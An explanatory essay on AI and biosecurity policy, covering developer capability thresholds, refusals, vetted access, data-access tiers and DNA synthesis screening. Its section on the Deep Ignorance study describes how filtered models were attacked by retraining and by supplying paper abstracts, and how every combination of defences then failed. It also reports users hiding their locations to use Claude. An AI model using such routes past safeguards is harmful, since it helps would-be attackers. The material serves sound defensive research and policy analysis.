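OpenAI notes in its Preparedness Framework that basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but that the knowledge needed to build a weapon is extensive and classified, and that fissile material is hard to get. It therefore studies nuclear risks but doesn't track them as closely as biological ones. Besides public availability, this reasoning relies on obstacles that a chatbot could do little about, and some of those are lower in biology.

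### How the classifications changed

More than a year after its GPT-4 trial, OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that even its most advanced models "aren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks" in areas such as biology, though it expected this to change soon. In June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) predicted that upcoming models would reach the framework's High capability level.

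In July 2025 OpenAI applied the High classification to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. It did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could give a novice that much help. According to the company's governance framework, OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had done so.

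OpenAI's precautionary approach reversed the burden of proof. People who argue from public availability usually want evidence that a model adds risk before they will accept restrictions, whereas OpenAI needs evidence that a model does not add much risk before it will go without restrictions. The two sides can therefore reach opposite decisions from the same inconclusive trial, such as Hong's, whose results are consistent both with no effect and with a doubling of novices' success.

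In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 reached CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, but not CB-2.

Anthropic's judgement that a model has reached CB-1 counts against the argument from public availability. Scientists and historians have written the most about known weapons, so a model should add the least there. If Anthropic is right, a model can add a lot even where the most information is already public. But the company made this judgement without a completed laboratory trial of 2026 models, and a cautious company may classify a model as more dangerous than it is.

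### Applying safeguards to public information

A developer can agree that information is public and still refuse to help someone use it. Similarly, a driving instructor would refuse to teach a customer who has said he wants to run somebody over, even knowing that every manoeuvre is on YouTube, because lessons might help that customer in ways that a video would not.

OpenAI's policy on biology takes a similar approach, though a chatbot usually has much less information about its users' intentions. In its June 2025 post, the company said that for dual-use requests it trains models to give the public "high-level insights" and withhold the detail a novice would need to misuse them. It regards step-by-step instructions and help with wet-lab troubleshooting as risky. The policy doesn't depend on whether a fact has been published, and a model can still explain how a disease spreads. Withholding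 that explanation would achieve very little, because textbooks already contain it. OpenAI is also developing ways to give vetted institutions fuller access.

The company had already put early versions of these safeguards on models such as o3, which it judged below the High threshold. It wrote that it would not be acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how much protection was enough.

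A safeguard can be worthwhile even if the model probably adds nothing. In the invented example used earlier to calculate marginal risk, a model that improved both information and skill added 125 expected deaths a year. If a developer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its model adds nothing to what the internet provides and a 10 per cent chance that it has this effect, the expected increase is 12.5 deaths a year. Whether that justifies a safeguard depends on how many of those deaths it would prevent and how much legitimate research it would obstruct.

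The state laws exclude certain public information from their definitions of catastrophic risk, but they do not require chatbots to provide it. A developer can rely on the exclusion when it decides what to report to the state and still train its model to refuse requests for that information.

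## Whether restricting information still helps

Restricting information that is already public can still affect who notices a fact, how much help people get in using it, and which facts become public next. But some restrictions only hinder honest scientists, because an attacker can read the published paper instead. For this reason, many people find it pointless when a chatbot refuses to explain something that is already in a library.

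### When repeating public information does harm

In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) judge information partly by how much capacity for harm it adds to "what is already widely available". By that test, a chatbot that explains how vaccines work adds none, since school textbooks explain it too.

The test is harder to apply because the answer depends on who might misuse the information. If the only likely attackers are a few highly skilled people, scientists can share an easily discovered insight fairly safely. The attackers probably have it already, and defenders may benefit. If there are many unskilled attackers, publicising the same insight is risky, because a lot of them would never have thought of it.

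Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. One piece of information matters less while many others are missing, and the hardest piece to find matters most. Their paper predates chatbots, but the comparison explains how collecting public information can add to the danger. Someone who reads a good summary of ten papers gets ten pieces at once, even though none of them is new.

Public attention can also do harm. According to Lewis and colleagues, when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons were useful and started its own programme. Esvelt (2018) describes a more recent example in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*. After scientists published their synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, news coverage explained the implications to a much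 larger audience than the paper would have reached.

Some restrictions warrant caution because a public dispute over whether to suppress a paper draws attention to it, and attackers can learn from the dispute which approaches experts fear. For this reason, Lewis and colleagues think late attempts at secrecy can be counterproductive. A chatbot's refusal attracts less attention because only the user sees it, but that user still learns that the subject is sensitive.

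Nobody can undo a disclosure once other people have copies. A journal that withdraws a paper removes only its own copy, and the withdrawal may send more readers looking for the others. But a scientist who withholds a result can still publish it later if it turns out to be harmless. Lewis and colleagues point out that information becomes more hazardous if the technique needed to exploit it becomes much cheaper, so a judgement that was sensible at publication may be wrong ten years later.

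Trying to withdraw old papers is mostly futile, which is a reason to take more care before publishing new ones. But withholding information can also do harm. In the botulinum case, withholding a sequence delayed the research that found the toxin to be treatable. What to do about AI models remains a separate question, because a developer can change what information a model contains, or which users it assists, without changing access to the papers.

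### Removing text from a model's training data

Developers can leave papers out of a model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the non-profit AI lab EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether this prevents a model from learning sensitive biology. The study focused mainly on open-weight models because users can retrain them to stop refusing requests, but removing refusals doesn't give a model information it never learned.

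Researchers trained several language models from scratch, with the same design but different data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One model learned from unfiltered text. To filter the data for the others, the researchers first flagged as suspect any document containing at least two technical terms from a list. A language model had compiled the list from about 24,000 biology documents.

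The strictest filter removed every suspect document, about 8 per cent of the text in the main phase of training and 9 per cent in a shorter final phase. A milder version was just as strict in the main phase, but in the final phase it passed suspect documents to a second, much smaller AI model. That model separated documents about the sensitive subjects from those that only used some of the same words, which reduced the share removed to about 5 per cent. Running the second model took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

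The team then tested the models on questions from the WMDP benchmark, a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent right on the original test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format in which the model never saw the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did about as well as chance. The team saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

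They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models largely resisted relearning the material for 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run a hundred could run several thousand more for little extra money. They think good training data would be harder to get, and note that the WMDP documents and questions cost over $200,000 to make. This is hard to reconcile with the argument from public availability, because if people could easily find the relevant papers and tell which are sound, assembling the data should be cheap.

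The team also tried teaching the models false biology. This did not clearly help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that even false information made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering has a serious limit because a model that didn't learn harmful material in training can still use it when a prompt supplies it. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models did well. A second safeguard, called circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, and it made the models much worse at using the abstracts. But every combination of defences failed when the team both retrained a model and gave it the abstracts.

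A chatbot that can search the web might therefore find what its developer left out. In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a chatbot would probably add little to the risk, because the user could search without it. This argument from public availability works for their own questions, which they designed to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, but it works less well for something like the potter's guide, which draws on forty papers.

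Filtering changes what a model can tell people from memory, but the papers stay online, as do the unfiltered models that other developers have already released. Filtering may also work less well on larger models, which might infer the missing facts from the biology left in their training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested one size of model, on multiple-choice questions, and trained it only until the unfiltered version got half the questions right on the standard test.

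Filtering also has a drawback for medicine, because a filter that removes one document in twelve for containing certain words will remove a good deal of ordinary research on infectious disease. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this might affect their models in ways standard tests would miss, though they expect better filters to reduce the loss.

### Refusals and vetted access

A company that runs its model on its own servers can instead leave the knowledge in and decide who gets to use it. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), companies use software to detect suspicious questions and either block them or give a prepared "safe" response. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also monitor accounts and have trusted access programmes, in which they vet users before giving them the most advanced capabilities.

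When an AI model refuses a request, it mainly withholds explanation and troubleshooting, since anyone who knows where to look can still find the published facts. Lewis and colleagues observe that information can substitute for other resources an attacker lacks. For example, troubleshooting advice can partly make up for not having a trained colleague.

One company's refusals don't stop other companies' models from answering. If an open-weight model nearly as good will answer the same question, the refusal delays a determined user by perhaps an hour. Refusals help more when closed models are much more capable than open-weight ones, but that gap has been narrowing.

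Restricting information hinders people doing legitimate work, who may ask the same questions as attackers. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes the trade-off between aggressive safeguards that block real research and permissive ones that let dangerous activity through.

Because attackers are so rare, even a very accurate filter can block far more honest researchers than attackers. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 100,000 people a year ask a chatbot for help with virology experiments and ten of them mean harm. A filter that blocks 90 per cent of the ten and 5 per cent of everyone else would stop nine attackers and about 5,000 honest researchers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the nine would have done and how badly the 5,000 needed the help.

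Vetting makes the trade-off less severe. If 4,000 of those researchers can prove who they are and get access, the filter obstructs 1,000 people instead of 5,000. It still stops the nine attackers if none of them can pass the vetting, but some could. The Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters would presumably have passed any credential check. Vetting works better against novices, who have no laboratory to vouch for them, but some honest people also lack one, such as students and scientists at small or poorly funded institutions.

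A similar approach could apply to biological design tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, summarises a framework that Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit. They sort the tools into four levels of risk. A program that predicts how proteins interact might be at the lowest level and need no checks on its users. At the highest level, users would have to document their project and have their institution oversee it. The checks also depend on whether people download the tool or use it on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor what they do.

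The blog's author admires the framework but doubts that universities will adopt it. Scientists earn promotion by releasing their code and models openly, and it took years to persuade promotion committees to credit even that. Most committees would not consider a restricted release much of an achievement, and the laboratory would have to pay to keep the service running.

A filtered model can still use documents it is given, and vetted access could also turn this weakness into an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without the sensitive biology, keep that material in a separate library, and give only trusted users a version that can consult it. Anyone else who got past the ordinary version's refusals would then get little sensitive information from it.

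### Biosecurity Data Levels

Filtering and refusals both deal with information that is already public. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling some data before it becomes public. The proposal mainly addresses AI models trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences, rather than chatbots. It would cover only newly created data. The US research policy of July 2026 also affects only future findings, but it regulates which experiments scientists may run rather than what they do with their data.

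The proposal has five tiers, called Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). Each is defined by what an AI model could learn from the data.

| Tier | What an AI model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a log of who uses the data |
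| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Users must prove their identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Someone must approve the use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the known natural strains | Screening beforehand, plus the strictest security |

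For the top two tiers, scientists would work in a *trusted research environment*. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that pass a check could leave. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way through a service called OpenSAFELY. Training a large AI model inside such a system would take far more computing power than these services usually provide.

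The case for the tiers depends on whether withholding data makes models worse, and some evidence suggests it does. ESM3, an AI model of proteins, did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model was poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors later trained Evo 2 on sequences from such viruses, and its predictions improved.

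The Evo 2 result suggests that the data matters, but it supports the tiers less than it might seem to. The co-authors put back the data the developers had left out, presumably using sequences from public databases, and controls on new data would not stop other people from doing the same.

Bloomfield and colleagues place more weight on *functional data*, meaning laboratory measurements of what a change to a virus does. Living things are so complicated that a genome alone is a poor guide to these effects, and the measurements are expensive and take expertise. An attacker can't easily recreate them if a laboratory keeps them behind a login. However, Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive, and say the tiers will need revising if that approach works more widely.

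More than 100 researchers endorsed the principle of data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists drew up early rules for genetic engineering. Agreeing on what belongs in each tier would probably have been harder. Jassi Pannu, a senior member of Bloomfield's team, says no expert-backed framework yet identifies which datasets pose meaningful risks, according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). She thinks legitimate researchers should have access to the data, but objects to "posting it anonymously on the internet", where nobody can track the downloads.

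Bloomfield and colleagues try to avoid the problems that existing access rules have caused. The NIH committees that control access to human genetic data, for example, can take months to answer a request. Scientists have also complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues propose an independent Pathogen Data Board that would write clear rules with guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. They would apply the rules to privately funded scientists too, and want Congress to pay for a shared secure system so that small laboratories can afford to comply. Other countries would eventually have to adopt similar rules, since a dataset published openly in one country is available in all of them.

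These provisions would reduce the burden on defenders, but only if governments fund and staff them properly. A board that missed its deadlines would delay vaccine researchers, as the NIH committees sometimes do.

### What would have happened in January 2020?

Delay does the most harm in an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), another post by the University of Virginia academic, applies the tiers to the first weeks of the pandemic. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus entered human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

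The post suggests that much of this early work could have fallen under BDL-3 or even BDL-4, because it linked changes in the virus to the virus's ability to infect cells or escape antibodies. On a literal reading of the tiers, even the genome would have been BDL-1, so people would have needed managed access to see it.

Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem and say policymakers should remove restrictions on data about any pathogen causing "a significant and ongoing disease outbreak". A shorter version of their proposal, published in *Science*, would let expert panels make such exceptions.

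The blog's author replies that the exception would be hardest to use when it mattered most. In January 2020 nobody knew how far the virus would spread. A panel would have had to judge whether the outbreak was significant before it had the evidence, and perhaps before its members had met. Even a short delay could have held back vaccines and tests. The author still likes the proposal, preferring rules set in advance to restrictions improvised in a crisis.

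This is a good objection to a panel that has to vote before anyone can share data. It is weaker against an automatic exemption, such as one that lifts the tiers as soon as health officials confirm human infections with a new virus and lets the panel restrict later data if the outbreak fades. Researchers with standing approval could also have started work at once, so the delay would have mainly affected people without it. That might have been a lot of people in January 2020, because scientists from many fields switched to studying the coronavirus.

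An automatic exemption would sometimes release sensitive data about a virus that then disappeared, and nobody could take the data back. But time lost at the start of a pandemic can't be recovered either. Erring towards release seems right for outbreaks of new human viruses, even if caution is right the rest of the time, because these outbreaks are fairly rare and the data is so valuable when they happen.

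### Controls on physical steps

Attackers who have all the information they want still need materials. Controls on materials work equally well whether an attacker learned from a chatbot, a paper or a colleague, so their value doesn't depend on how much information is already public.

The main control under discussion is screening orders for synthetic DNA. A laboratory that needs a particular stretch of DNA can send the sequence to a company as a text file and get the physical molecule by post. A company that screens orders checks whether the sequence is dangerous and whether the customer is legitimate. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, calls these companies "the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists".

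The earlier formula for risk shows why physical controls appeal to people who think information can't be recalled. In the invented example, a model that improved attackers' information and skill raised expected deaths from 160 a year to 285. The attackers also needed "everything else", including materials, and had a 0.1 chance of getting it. If physical controls halved that chance to 0.05, expected deaths would fall to about 143 a year, fewer than before the model arrived, even though the model's knowledge would be unchanged.

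NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the White House issued a new national policy on DNA screening on 5 November 2026, replacing a framework from 2024. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders with a system verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also requires benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, to refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised.

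The government will phase in the policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. Recipients who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Because the policy works through federal funding, it does not bind privately funded buyers.

Extending the requirement to everyone would take legislation. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741, which would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene-synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. Both bills have bipartisan support, and major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market. In mid-November 2026 NTI urged Congress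 to merge the two bills and pass the combined bill early in the next session, which begins in January 2027.

Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are making similar efforts. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks US rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to meet them to sell to American customers.

Screening also burdens honest scientists, though anyone who orders DNA already gives the company a delivery address. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) include cheap and easy access for legitimate customers among their goals for 2030. They also want policies and disclosures to leave attackers uncertain about how individual suppliers screen. So even a control on materials works better if some information stays private.

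### Public-health defences

Better public-health defences reduce the harm from an attack that succeeds. Vaccines and treatments do this directly, surveillance gives health officials more time to respond, and cleaner indoor air can slow an airborne disease before anyone has identified the cause. These measures would also help against natural outbreaks, so money spent on them is not wasted if nobody ever attacks. Kaelber (2026) writes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that Anthropic's report of scientists concealing their locations to use Claude has added to the debate over whether to slow AI down. Stronger defences would be useful whether or not AI is slowed down.

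However, defenders do need dual-use information. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and some critics thought the paper should never have been published. Lewis and colleagues think it gave attackers much more of what they would need than the botulinum sequence did. But they also report that some experts welcomed the paper because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough and prompted work on drugs to treat smallpox. Without the paper, that work would probably have started later.
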